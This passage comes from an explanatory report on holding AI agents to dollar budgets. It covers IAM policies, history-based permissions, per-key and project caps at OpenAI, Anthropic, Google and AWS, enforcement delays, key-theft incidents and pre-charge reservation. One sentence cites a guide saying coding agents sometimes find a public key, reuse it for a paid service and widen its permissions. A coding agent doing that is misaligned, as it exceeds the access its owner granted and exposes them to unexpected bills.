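The number of copies is a bigger weakness. The DN42 agent kept reapplying its template, and a rule about machine types would have let it build one set of small machines after another. A limit on the number of machines would have stopped that, but AWS can only enforce such a limit by counting the machines already running. Peng lists live cloud quotas among the conditions that depend on changing records. So the ceiling in the formula already relies partly on a check that tracks a running count, although it counts machines rather than dollars.

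The policy helps least with metered calls. A rule that allowed only Haiku, the one model the Bedrock agency needed, would have kept the thieves away from the more expensive Claude models, and they might have lost interest in the key. If they had stayed, the same volume of use would have cost $1,400, assuming Haiku's price was a tenth of the average for the calls they actually made. A list of permitted services would probably have done little about the accounting agent, whose calls all seem to have been part of its job.

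Schmidt recommends budgets and anomaly detection "as the safety net when everything else fails", so he doesn't claim that permissions can cap total spending. InfoQ draws a stronger conclusion, which seems right for the DN42 machines as the agent first ordered them but is less convincing for the Bedrock theft, where the thieves could have kept using the permitted model. The policy is still worth having because it can slow a loss of thousands of dollars a day enough for a person to notice it.

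An organisation also sets its spending limits for all tasks at once, so they have to be loose enough for the most expensive legitimate task. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a company that caps an agent's payments at $500 per transaction. If a user asks the agent to pay $100, a payment of $499 is within the company's rule but far exceeds the user's instruction.

### Permissions that remember

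For decades, computer scientists have studied permissions that depend on past actions. *Safer in the Clouds (Extended Abstract)* (2010) cites a 1999 work by Chaudhary on history-based access control for mobile code and a 2003 paper by Abadi and Fournet on access control based on execution history. In their preprint on resources that agents acquire, Zhu and Wang mention usage control, a model in which the attributes behind a permission can change while the permission is in use.

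Ordinary tokens don't keep track of past use, partly because doing so would remove much of their convenience. A service can check a signed token without contacting whoever issued it. If the token recorded that $100 remained, it would be out of date after the first $1 call. The issuer would have to replace it with a $99 token and make sure that nobody could use the old one. *HCAP* (2018), a paper on permissions for connected household and industrial devices, makes the general point that frequent trips to a central server cancel the benefit of tokens that devices can check by themselves. It proposes putting rules about the order of actions inside the token and invalidating the current token each time somebody uses it.

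Cao and colleagues adapt OAuth instead. The developer of an application writes two small programs and registers them with the service. One is a policy, which takes the current request and a log of earlier ones and decides whether to allow the request. The other updates the log after each successful call. The service's check becomes:

allow if (action is within the granted scopes) and policy(request, log) = true

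Their examples include a trip planner that looks for bookings in a user's email. Under ordinary OAuth, it can read every message any number of times. With the added policy, it can read each message only once, so a thief who steals the token cannot read messages the planner has already processed. The application stores the log, and the service keeps a short cryptographic fingerprint of it so that it can reject an altered log or a resent old copy. In tests, this increased the response time of single-item requests by 4.3%.

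A rule of "at most 100 calls" at $1 each would amount to a $100 budget, so the approach comes close to what an agent's principal needs. Metered prices are harder to handle because the updating program receives the request and the old log, but not the final cost. In its published form, it could not record that a call reserved at $2 had cost $1.30. The log in the trip-planner example also belongs to a single email, whereas a task budget has to cover everything the agent buys. Cao and colleagues also assume that the developer who writes the policy is honest and competent, an assumption that would be much weaker if an agent wrote its own spending rules.

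In PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose in place of OAuth scopes, each service receives the user's instruction in ordinary language and uses a language model to work out which call to expect. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citibank balance from a Chase account, Chase works out that it should receive a single transfer to Citibank, equal to the Citibank balance divided by four. Citibank signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot invent a different figure. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user before accepting one of $101.

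Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 malicious calls, which changed amounts, swapped tools or skipped conditions such as a budget limit on a purchase. PAuth accepted all the legitimate tasks and blocked all the malicious calls. These results are excellent, but they come from the team's own benchmark and rest on demanding assumptions. The user has to review every task carefully and state it unambiguously, and every service needs a language model that translates the task correctly. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* avoids that translation step by using lists of permitted actions written by hand for each task, which nobody could do for every request in daily use.

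PAuth suits instructions that determine the payments, such as "Pay Bob $100." With "survey the home-battery market for up to $100," the agent must decide which records to buy and how many searches to run. The $100 may be the only precise part of such an instruction, and it limits the total cost of all the calls, not the cost of any single call.

Zhu and Wang (2026) reach a similar judgement in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. They write that PAuth controls individual operations more tightly but does not settle who owns a budget that several agents can use up. They also discuss AIP, an agent identity scheme whose tokens carry a dollar budget field. This field sets a limit for each token, and the software that runs the agents still has to add up the spending.

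Even a correct rule with access to the full history can fail if two requests arrive together. In Peng's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each ask to spend one more. Both checks use the total of 9, so both pass and the team ends up spending 11. Peng also sent 256 competing transfers against a budget with room for 50. When the software looked up the total first and recorded the spending afterwards, about 80 went through. Peng's system, which keeps other transfers from changing the total between the check and the charge, let through exactly 50.

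Some agent software already does part of this. Peng also ran a simulated purchasing workflow, with scripted agents instead of a language model, under two existing tools that track cumulative cost. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks and records an agent's daily cost in a single step, and no user exceeded the daily limit in any of the five runs. Under the other tool, Omnigent, as many as eight users exceeded it. But the Microsoft toolkit used that single step only for the daily cost. It checked the team's purchasing budget before the order went through, without setting the money aside, and one team overspent in every run.

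## Why does a limit on each key not hold a budget for a task?

An API provider could cap spending on each key, since it already reads the key on every request. It would add each charge to that key's total and refuse further requests once the total reached a set amount. A principal with $100 to spend on a job would then issue a key with a $100 cap. This works if one agent uses one key for one job and pays for nothing else, but most arrangements are more complicated because any number of programs can hold a copy of the same key.

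### Shared keys and separate caps

Suppose a small consultancy's agents all share one key. The consultancy starts five tasks with a budget of $100 each and caps the key at $500. If one agent gets stuck in a loop, it can spend the whole $500, and the other four tasks stop although nothing was wrong with them. Lowering the cap to $100 would limit what the loop could spend, but then all five tasks would have to share $100.

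A single cap on a key can't give each task its own $100 budget, because the provider keeps one total and doesn't know which task a request belongs to. If the tasks are for different clients, the total also doesn't show how much each client owes. Google acknowledges this limitation in its older "standard" keys, which link a request to a project for billing but "don't identify a caller".

Giving out separate keys creates the opposite problem, because the caps add up:

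most the task can spend = cap on key 1 + cap on key 2 + … + cap on key n

A task that uses 20 keys capped at $50 each can cost $1,000 without any key passing its cap. The keys don't have to exist at the same time. If a company replaces an agent's key every hour for security, and each new key comes with a fresh $50 cap, the agent can spend the same $1,000 in 20 hours.

The principal can make the caps add up to the budget, but then has to guess how much each helper will need. Say the survey of home batteries has five helpers with $20 each. The helper for Germany needs $35 because records cost more there, the one for Portugal needs only $5, and the other three need $20 each. The whole job would cost $100, as planned, but the German helper has to stop at $20 while $15 goes unused under the Portuguese helper's cap. Raising every cap to $35 would let all five finish, but they could then spend up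 to $175 in total.

### Limits per minute and per month

A rate limit is even worse at keeping a task within its budget. Under a limit of 60 calls a minute, an agent whose calls cost $0.10 each can spend $6 a minute, or $8,640 a day, without the provider refusing a request.

At $0.10 a call, a rate limit of one call every 86 seconds would hold daily spending to $100, or 1,000 calls. But agents work in bursts, and one that needed 30 quick searches would have to wait about 43 minutes for them. A daily quota is more practical because the agent can use its 1,000 calls at any time. However, it still counts calls rather than dollars, so a batch of unusually long answers could cost several times the expected amount.

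Google has daily quotas of this kind for some uses of Gemini, but it applies its rate limits to each project rather than to each key, so every agent in a project shares them. It also has rate limits based on spending, though these may not cover every account. Like OpenAI, Google raises the ordinary limits as a customer's usage and spending grow.

A monthly cap does limit dollars, but over the wrong period. Suppose an agent does a nightly job for about $100, under a cap of $3,000 a month. If it falls into a loop one evening and spends $6 a minute, it reaches the cap after 8 hours and 20 minutes. By morning, the agent has spent a month's money, and the job is blocked until the cap resets. If the cap resets while the loop is running, the agent can spend another $3,000. This example assumes that the cap takes effect instantly, which real caps don't.

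A slow task can also exceed its budget under a monthly cap, because the cap resets each month. A survey with a budget of $100 and a monthly cap of $100 could cost $300 if it ran from late January to early March. Monthly caps work much better for steady costs, such as those of serving a finished product's users, than for the cost of a job that starts and ends.

### What the providers put a cap on

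None of the three large model providers documents a general spending cap for individual keys. OpenAI offers hard monthly limits for an organisation or for one project within it. Both limits can apply to the same request, and a project's limit covers all traffic billed to that project.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a project is the workspace. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, a customer can cap each workspace's monthly spending, but only the workspace that Anthropic creates automatically for Claude Code supports limits for individual users. Each user of that workspace gets a separate key at sign-in. Some other keys don't belong to any workspace. A program using such a key specifies a workspace in each request, and may choose any workspace that the key's owner can use. An organisation's administrators can use all of its workspaces, so an agent holding an administrator's key of this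 type could exhaust one workspace's cap and keep spending in another, up to the organisation's own cap.

Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, announced a monthly cap that customers can set on a project's Gemini spending. Google's *Billing* explains that keys "have no independent billing settings", so the spending of every key in a project counts towards that project's cap. Customers who pay in advance are also limited by their credit balance. When it reaches zero, all keys in all projects on that billing account stop working, including those of agents that spent almost nothing.

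Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes the second kind, which covers a single service in a single project for one calendar month. Only four services are eligible: two that provide access to Google's AI models and two that run customers' own code. A budget also can't be set for a label, a tag that customers attach to resources to sort their costs, even though a label would be the natural way to mark everything that belongs to one task.

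| Provider | What a monthly cap can cover | Cap for a single key? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An organisation or a project | None documented |
| Anthropic | An organisation or a workspace | In effect, for Claude Code users |
| Google, Gemini billing | A billing account or a project | No |
| Google Cloud budgets | One eligible service in one project | No |

When a Google Cloud cap blocks useful work, the customer can lift it. The cap then won't trigger again that month unless the customer also raises the amount. If one of five tasks in a project is looping, lifting the cap so the other four can continue also lets the looping task resume.

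A customer can get closer to a task budget by creating a new project or workspace for every task. This is sensible for a few large jobs. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces by default, not counting archived ones, and a customer can end a task by archiving its workspace, which disables the workspace's keys. But according to Anthropic's instructions, customers set spending caps by hand on a web page, which would be tedious for a company that starts hundreds of tasks a day. Google Cloud lets a program create the budgets, but with either provider the allowance renews every month.

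Even a provider that offered task budgets could count only its own charges, because it doesn't receive the other providers' bills. Suppose the battery survey costs $40 at OpenAI, $30 at Google, $20 at AWS and $25 at the database vendor. The total is $115, but no company has billed more than $40, so a $100 cap at each would not stop the task. Together, the four caps would allow up to $400 in spending.

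Torii's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, a software vendor's blog post, makes the same point about employees. None of the five vendor caps it considers can total one person's spending across OpenAI, Claude and Gemini. Torii says it inferred this from the scope of the caps and measured nothing, but measurement is hardly necessary here. The customer has to add up the spending, for instance at a gateway that counts it by user or agent.

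### Keys that gained new powers

A cap on a key also helps only if the owner knows that the key can spend money. Some Google keys gained that ability years after Google issued them.

A website that shows a Google map needs a key, and Google's instructions tell developers to paste it into the page's code, where any visitor can read it. That was reasonable while the key mainly told Google which project to bill for the map. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, showed how such a key could become dangerous. Leon is a researcher at the security company Truffle Security. The steps are simple:

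1. A developer creates a key for a map and publishes it in a web page. By default, the key works with every service that is active in the project.
2. Later, somebody activates Gemini in the same project, perhaps for an experiment.
3. The old key now works for Gemini too, and Google doesn't warn the developer.

Anybody who copied the key from the page could then run up Gemini charges on the owner's account. Leon's team searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Some belonged to banks and security companies, and at least one was on a Google product's website. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reports that another company, Quokka, found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps. That figure counts all Google keys, whether or not they worked for Gemini.

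The owner of a Brazilian tyre shop's website, who posts as Lúcio, described what such a key cost his family in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum. Both his account and his analysis of Google's logs are self-reported, though he offered to share the data.

The shop usually paid Google about $44 a month. Lúcio had created a key for the site's map in 2021, and in December 2025 he activated Gemini to build a small tyre-classifying tool. On 10 June 2026, somebody used the map key to make about 594,000 Gemini calls in two hours, peaking at roughly 143 a second. Google charged the family's card four times in 31 minutes, in steps from 2,000 to 20,000 reais, and a fifth charge failed because the card had reached its limit. Lúcio puts the total at $14,000, which is more than 26 years of the shop's usual bills. When he first wrote,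 $6,500 of that was still pending.

A cap on the key for the tyre tool would have made no difference, because the attacker used another key. Lúcio would have needed a cap on that other key, which he had no reason to think could spend money on AI. A project cap would have covered both keys. Google had introduced project caps for Gemini three months earlier, so Lúcio's claim that it had no hard limit is not quite right. But customers have to switch these caps on, and the caps stop spending only after a delay, so he would still have incurred part of the bill.

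Google's own cap on the account probably offered little protection. The monthly cap is $250 for Tier 1, $2,000 for Tier 2 and at least $20,000 for Tier 3. An account qualifies for Tier 3 once it has paid a total of $1,000 for any Google Cloud products and 30 days have passed since its first payment. At $44 a month for web hosting, the shop would have paid that much in about two years, so it may have had a monthly Gemini cap of $20,000 or more before it had used Gemini much.

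Other customers describe similar cases in the forum threads *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours* and *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, which concern a browser key and a map key from 2018. These bills are also self-reported. Leon's scan is stronger evidence that the fault was widespread, although it doesn't show how many of the keys were abused.

Truffle Security reported the fault to Google on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after the researchers had sent examples from Google's own sites, and then began blocking exposed keys from Gemini. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes the main repair, which took effect on 19 June 2026, nine days after the attack on the tyre shop's account.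 Gemini now rejects keys that have no restriction on which services they can call. Google also planned to stop accepting standard keys for Gemini by September 2026. Their replacements work only with Gemini by default, and each acts under a named identity in the customer's account.

Truffle Security thinks this fixes the core problem, and for Gemini it probably does. But customers or their agents can still manually add services to a key's permissions. *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, a guide from Abbi Labs, which sells security scans, describes coding agents that find a public key in an app's settings, reuse it for a paid service and add that service to the key's permissions. Abbi Labs doesn't say how often this happens.

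### One key per agent

A separate, short-lived key for each agent is still worth having, ideally with its own cap. If one agent loops or a thief steals its key, the cap limits the loss, and the owner can revoke the key without interrupting the other agents. The expiry time also limits the loss if the cap fails. A key that lasts an hour and allows 20 calls a minute at one cent each can't cost more than $12.

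With separate keys, an owner can also trace who spent what. Lúcio could trace 593,546 of the calls to the map key because Google's monitoring data recorded which key made each call. If his tyre tool and his website had shared one key, he could not have worked out from that record which of them had leaked it. Google's new keys should make such tracing easier, since each is tied to an identity, but Google notes that their requests don't appear in its usage figures for those identities.

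Using a separate key for each project does little to protect a key that everyone has forgotten. *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, said he used a different key for each project and separate billing accounts. An attacker found an old key in a project Davies had published and made more than 60,000 requests overnight. The bill came to about $18,400, despite his $7 budget and a spending cap of $1,400. More keys are harder to keep track of, so a company that gives each agent its own key should also make the keys expire. If Davies's old key had expired when he finished the project, the attacker could not have used it.

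For one agent doing one task with one provider, a capped key can be enough. Suppose an agent summarises a batch of documents overnight with a single language model. Its key has a $20 cap and expires in the morning, and the agent can't create or renew keys. All of the task's spending then goes through that key, so it can exceed $20 only if the provider is slow to enforce the cap. Most providers don't cap individual keys, so in practice the customer would create a project or workspace containing only this key and cap that instead.

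A key's limit stops matching the task's budget when the agent starts a helper with its own key, pays a second provider, or shares an allowance with the same person's other agents. A developer who runs five Claude Code agents at the same time has one monthly limit for all of them, which protects the employer from a very large bill but lets any one agent use up the others' money. The battery survey has six agents and at least four companies to pay. Even a perfect cap on each agent's language-model key would not cover the searches, the database records or the rented machine, and the machine would keep adding charges after the key of the agent that rented it had expired.

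## Why do billing alerts and automatic cut-offs come too late?

Even if a provider offered a cap that covered exactly one task, some overspending would still get through, because billing systems work from records of past usage. An alert or cut-off compares a total with a threshold, and the agent can keep spending while earlier charges are still being added to that total.

### From a request to a block

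Say an agent sends a long report to a language model and asks for a summary. The charge goes through several stages before it can stop anything:

1. The model reads the report and writes the summary.
2. The server meters the request, recording perhaps 90,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens.
3. The billing system prices the usage. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the request costs 40 cents.
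4. The system adds the 40 cents to the account's monthly total, along with charges from every other server that handled the account's requests.
5. It compares the total with the threshold, and sends an alert or starts an automatic response if the total is too high.
6. Somebody reads the alert and decides what to do, or a program revokes a key or shuts down a machine.
7. The order to refuse further requests reaches the provider's servers, some sooner than others.

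The enforcement delay is the time all this takes, and it limits how far the spending can run over:

overshoot ≤ (peak spending rate × enforcement delay) + cost of work in progress

If an agent passes its limit at noon and the block takes effect at 12:10, the agent can exceed the limit by at most ten minutes' spending at its fastest rate, plus the cost of any requests that the provider accepted before 12:10 and finishes afterwards. Ten helpers each waiting for a $2 answer at 12:10 would add $20.

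The bound holds only if the block stops every kind of spending, including machines that the agent has already rented.

### What ten minutes can cost

The table applies several delays to the average spending rates of the four bills described earlier, leaving out work in progress.

| Case | Average per hour | Ten minutes | Twelve hours | One day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan | $272 | $45 | $3,300 | $6,500 |
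| Bedrock keys | $583 | $97 | $7,000 | $14,000 |
| Gemini key | $1,715 | $286 | $20,600 | $41,200 |
| Accounting agent | $50,000 | $8,300 | $600,000 | $1.2 million |

The accounting agent ran for less than an hour, so its last two figures are extrapolations. For the Gemini theft, which cost $82,314 in 48 hours, shortening the delay from a day to ten minutes would have reduced the overshoot from about $41,000 to about $286, a loss a small firm could survive.

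A ten-minute delay is still far too long at the accounting agent's speed. It allows an overshoot of $8,300, which is 83 times a task budget of $100. To keep the overshoot below $10, the delay would have to be less than three-quarters of a second.

These figures are probably too low, because the formula needs the peak rate and the published accounts mostly give averages. In the attack on the Brazilian tyre shop's map key, calls averaged about 83 a second but peaked at 143. If all the calls cost about the same, the worst ten minutes could have cost 1.7 times as much as an average ten minutes.

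Rate limits can't enforce a budget by themselves, but they help here because they limit how fast an agent can spend. The agent in the earlier example was held to $6 a minute, so a ten-minute delay costs at most $60. Its owner could set the cap at $40 and be fairly confident of staying within $100. Without a rate limit, the owner can't know how large a safety margin to leave.

### The delays that providers admit to

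AWS updates the data in its Budgets service up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. An agent that passes a threshold just after one update could keep spending for half a day before the next. AWS also warns that charges can take time to reach the billing data, and that costs may pass the threshold before any notice goes out.

AWS's other rules for these alerts also suit steady business costs better than agents. AWS sends an alert on actual spending only once per budget period, when the total first reaches the threshold. If an agent stuck in a loop triggers the alert on the 3rd of the month, a second loop on the 20th won't trigger it again. Alerts based on forecasts need about five weeks of usage data, so they don't help in an account opened for an agent last week.

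An AWS budget can also trigger an action, such as stopping machines or applying a policy that forbids new ones. The action waits for the same billing data, and its effect may not last. If the machines belong to an auto scaling group, which AWS keeps at a chosen size, AWS replaces the ones the budget stopped. To prevent this, the customer needs a second action that removes the group's permission to start replacements. AWS has also introduced spend limits that pause a whole project, but it describes these as a type of budget, so they may depend on the same slow data.

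Tobias Schmidt recommended anomaly detection as part of a safety net, but AWS did not extend it to other companies' models on Bedrock, including Anthropic's Claude, until 19 August 2026 (AWS, 2026). Before then, it would apparently have missed a burst of stolen Claude usage.

Google's spending caps work much faster. Stephen and Babar write that the Gemini project caps Google introduced in March 2026 have a delay of about ten minutes, and that customers are responsible for whatever they spend in that time.

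Google Cloud's newer spend caps act faster on some services by estimating costs from list prices. Actual costs usually take up to a day to appear in Google's reports, sometimes longer, and caps on services without an estimate are still subject to that delay. The estimates ignore discounts, so a customer who pays 20% below list price and sets a $100 cap would lose access after spending about $80.

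After a Google Cloud cap takes effect, Google still finishes and charges for requests in progress, and persistent resources such as storage and running machines continue to cost money. Google bills any overshoot as usual and advises customers to set the cap "slightly below" their absolute limit. A small margin is reasonable for a website with steady traffic, but a faulty agent could need a margin larger than its whole budget.

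OpenAI says its hard limits take effect after a delay because information about a limit needs time to spread through its system, but it does not say how long this takes.

An alert without a cut-off also only helps if someone reads it. The Mexican firm in the Gemini theft normally spent $180 a month, so it might have chosen a threshold of $500. Google Cloud sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of a spend cap. At the thief's average rate, spending would have reached 50% after about 9 minutes and 100% after about 17. With a ten-minute lag in the totals, the first email would have gone out after about 19 minutes, when spending had already passed $500. If the email arrived at night, the firm might not have seen it for hours.

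### OpenAI's hard limits, withdrawn and restored

For about a year, OpenAI's customers had alerts but no dependable cut-off. When OpenAI introduced projects in May 2024, it had originally promised on the settings page to reject requests once a project passed its monthly cap. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, was delighted because he could now publish an experiment without risking bankruptcy if it became popular.

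OpenAI turned these caps into notices in 2025, seemingly starting with the limit for whole organisations. In *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users found that this limit had become an alert and complained that nobody had told them. The customer who started another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, then tested a project with a $1 budget. OpenAI sent a warning email but kept accepting requests after the project had spent the dollar. According to the customer, OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits only triggered notices and that the documentation was wrong.

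That second thread probably dates from around the start of July 2025. This is consistent with *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings*, an October post on the discussion site Hacker News in which ea016 wrote that the change had come "a few months ago". Another forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, appears to quote OpenAI's revised wording, which described a budget as a soft threshold that did not interrupt requests.

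The removal may not have reached every account at once. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, from spring 2026, one customer said that project caps had worked until five days earlier, usually cutting off a few minutes late and a few dollars over. The same customer also reported a project that had spent $1,800 against a $1,000 cap. Others replied that there had been no working caps for about a year. In March 2026 the trade publication PPC Land (2026) still listed OpenAI among the providers whose caps halt access.

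OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the return of hard limits to 22 July 2026, for both organisations and projects.

In the meantime, customers had to build their own cut-offs. The customer who had tested the $1 project planned a program that would monitor a project's spending and restrict its models at the threshold. But another user pointed out that OpenAI's usage data sometimes arrives late. The program would also add its own enforcement delay to OpenAI's.

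### Reports of limits that failed

Several customers say their spending went well over a cap or prepaid balance. No one has independently verified these reports, and some have more than one possible explanation.

David (2026), in *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, writes on Google's developer forum that his project reached €1,006.55 on 30–31 May 2026, although he had set a monthly limit of €600. He also mentions a spike of €409.29 on those two days. If both figures count the same charges, he had spent about €597 before the spike, so almost all of the spike came after he reached the limit. A ten-minute delay could explain this only if the project was spending more than €2,400 an hour. That is possible, since the attack on the tyre shop's key was faster, but if the charges were spread over many hours, the limit failed. His post doesn't give hourly figures,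 so it doesn't show which happened.

The largest overrun relative to the limit comes from an OpenAI customer who ran an agent called OpenClaw on a rented server. In *[CRITICAL BILLING BUG] $563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026), posted on 24 April, the customer says that a prepaid balance of $5 fell to minus $563.88. OpenAI reportedly recorded the use of more than 23 million tokens after the balance ran out, while the customer's server was receiving quota-exhausted errors.

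Both could be true if only some of OpenAI's servers had registered the empty balance, or if earlier usage was recorded late. The price is harder to explain, because the debt works out at about $24.50 per million tokens, whereas OpenAI now charges $4 for input and $20 for output on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model. Agents usually send much more text than they receive, so this one must have used an expensive model, unless the figures are wrong.

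The customer also quotes a support representative as saying that prepaid credits "do not always function as an immediate hard stop in real time". But according to *I'd like OpenAI to allow setting a hard limit as well*, OpenAI told customers on its billing page that requests would stop working when the balance reached $0. A reply in *Negative Credit Balance* points out that OpenAI's help article on prepaid billing does mention delayed billing and negative balances.

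In a third case, reported in *URGENT*, somebody broke into a customer's OpenAI account on 9 May 2026 and sent many requests in parallel. The customer says these cost more than $4,000 in a day, despite a "hard limit" of $700. OpenAI did not restore enforceable limits until July, so the customer's limit may have been only an alert.

Billing errors cause some of the other complaints, since a cap works only if the metering and pricing behind it are accurate. One customer in *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026) reports a bill of more than A$100 despite a limit of A$2, around the time of a known fault in Google's billing.

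### Automatic top-ups

A prepaid balance ought to be the simplest spending limit of all, because the customer can lose only what is in the account, plus any overshoot. Automatic top-ups undo this. Whenever the balance runs low, the provider charges the customer's card and fills it up again:

most the customer can spend = starting balance + (size of top-up × number of top-ups)

If nothing limits the number of top-ups, the balance doesn't limit the spending.

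In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, ran up charges of just under $500. While he was travelling in Europe, the agent got stuck in a loop on his home computer, reviewing the same data. Each time his credit ran low, OpenAI charged him another $5, on some days more than 20 times, for a total of roughly 100 top-ups. He blames himself for never setting a limit on them, and he got no refund.

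A $5 charge is easy to overlook on a card statement, and a poor data connection kept Albergotti from checking on the agent. If top-ups had been switched off, the agent would have stopped when the first credit ran out.

OpenAI recommends automatic reloading to business customers to prevent interruptions in Codex, so its purpose is the opposite of a cap's. Users can set a minimum balance, a target balance and an optional monthly limit on reloads. A user with $20 in the account and a $30 monthly reload limit should be able to spend at most $50 in a month, apart from any overshoot.

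That limit may not always work either. In *Enabling auto-reload on an API key has silently enabled uncapped auto-reload*, a customer with those settings reports that OpenAI charged $192.24 in top-ups within two days in August 2026. The customer suspects that a second reload setting, in the linked ChatGPT account, had switched on without a limit. In another unverified report, *ChatGPT Business*, a company disputes $5,176.40 after 296 credit charges in six days.

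### Why providers put up with the delay

Keeping an exact, up-to-date total of usage requires a central record that every server checks before it accepts a request. A large provider handles requests on thousands of servers in several regions, so each check makes the customer wait a little longer, and if the record fails, everyone's requests may fail too. Providers can avoid both problems by letting each server report its usage in batches and adding up the reports later.

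Cost is only part of the explanation. *Beyond rate limits*, by OpenAI engineer Cohen (2026), describes the system behind purchased credits for Codex and the video generator Sora. The system counts every request against rate limits immediately, so OpenAI can evidently count quickly when it wants to. For credits, the system immediately checks that the user has enough left, but subtracts the charge a moment later.

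Cohen says the balance is slightly out of date because OpenAI wants to be able to prove that each charge was correct. It keeps separate records of what the user did, what OpenAI charged for it, and how the balance changed, and each record triggers the next. Every event has a fixed identifier, so the system can't charge for it twice. OpenAI can replay the records to check the result. If a user spends more than their balance before it updates, OpenAI refunds the difference.

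OpenAI pays for the overshoot under this scheme, so it has a reason to keep the delay short. Google has less reason to do so, since its customers pay. Cohen's account covers only Codex and Sora credits, so it doesn't contradict the customer who says OpenAI billed for hundreds of dollars of API usage beyond a $5 balance.

Providers also worry about cutting off a customer by mistake. OpenAI (2025) reported that on 26 February 2025 a faulty script moved some customers from monthly billing to prepaid credit. They had no reason to hold any credit, so OpenAI's servers refused their requests for about two hours. Google's customers describe a similar problem in a forum thread also titled *URGENT*. One bought about R$198 of credit, but it didn't reach the balance that Gemini checks, and all their keys stopped working.

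Restoring service can be slow too. After a customer lifts a Google Cloud cap, the service may take up to an hour to recover fully. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* warns that newly bought credit may take a few minutes to appear.

A billing fault in August 2025 could have hurt customers with or without a cap. PPC Land recounts that Google charged Gemini users for images they had never generated, more than $70,000 in one reported case, and later promised to refund the charges. PPC Land argues that a cap of, say, $100 would have contained the damage. But the cap would also have shut off developers who had really spent only a few dollars.

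How much a false cut-off matters depends on what it interrupts. A two-hour stoppage would make the battery survey two hours late, but if it hit an online shop's customer-service system, the shop would lose sales that a refund from the provider wouldn't recover. Many people running agents would probably accept a cap that sometimes acts too early, whereas the shop would prefer one that acts a little late. AWS seems to recognise this difference, since it designed its project limits for experiments and learning, and suggests them for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable.

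### Alerts on actions

Customers can set up alerts based on actions as well as on bills. Cloud providers record actions such as starting a machine or creating a key, and a customer can write a rule that sends a message or runs a program when one of them occurs. These messages typically arrive within minutes. Alerts from AWS Budgets take hours, as KodeKloud, a training company, notes in a comparison of AWS's controls.

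In the DN42 case, a rule to report any machine with 48 or more virtual processors would have flagged the first one the agent rented. At the bill's average rate, a five-minute delay would have cost about $23. Because a machine's hourly price is known when it starts, the message to the operator could also have included the cost of running it all day, whereas a billing alert can report only what the machine has already cost.

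The tyre shop's key had never been used to call Gemini before the attack. An alert set to go out when an old key is first used for a new service would have been sent almost immediately, while the bill was still small.

Setting alerts for metered calls is harder. No single call by the accounting agent was unusual, so an alert would have needed a threshold for the number of calls. A low threshold will produce false alarms that staff begin to ignore, and a high one will miss an agent making fewer but more expensive calls. Somebody also has to think of the right action in advance.

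A program can shut down the machine as soon as the notice arrives, without waiting for a person, but somebody may still need that machine.

For some services, AWS already blocks over-budget work before it begins. *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (AWS, 2025) describes a spending limit for each quantum computer a customer uses. When the customer submits a task, AWS rejects it if it would cost more than the remaining budget. This check is easier than it would be for a language model, because the customer specifies how many times the quantum program should run, so AWS can work out the price beforehand.

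AWS announced something similar for language models in December 2026. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) reports that AWS's Bedrock Gateway lets a company set a dollar limit for each user and group. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the gateway enforces these budgets before a request reaches the model. Goldstuck also writes that companies can monitor their spending "within minutes". If the gateway checks requests against a total that is a few minutes old, a group of fast agents could still send thousands of requests before the total is updated.

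## Can a check before every charge hold the limit?

A check before every charge can hold a single agent to its limit, as long as every paid action goes through the check and has a known maximum price. Because the check comes before the charge, it doesn't depend on late billing data. But the cost of a model's answer isn't known in advance, so the check has to assume the maximum.

### One call, step by step

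Suppose the agent researching home batteries has 80 cents left of its $100. It wants a language model to compare 60,000 tokens of notes, and it limits the answer to 8,000 tokens. In this example the model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the rates that Anthropic's gateway applies to a model it doesn't recognise. The software that keeps the budget starts with this sum:

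maximum charge = (input tokens × input price) + (longest permitted answer × output price)

| Step | What happens | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | The notes cost 30 cents and a full-length answer would cost 20, so the maximum is 50 cents | $0.80 |
| Check | The balance covers 50 cents, so the call may go ahead | $0.80 |
| Reserve | The software sets aside 50 cents | $0.30 |
| Call | The model writes 2,400 tokens for 6 cents, so the whole call costs 36 cents | $0.30 |
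| Settle | The software records the 36 cents and returns the other 14 | $0.44 |

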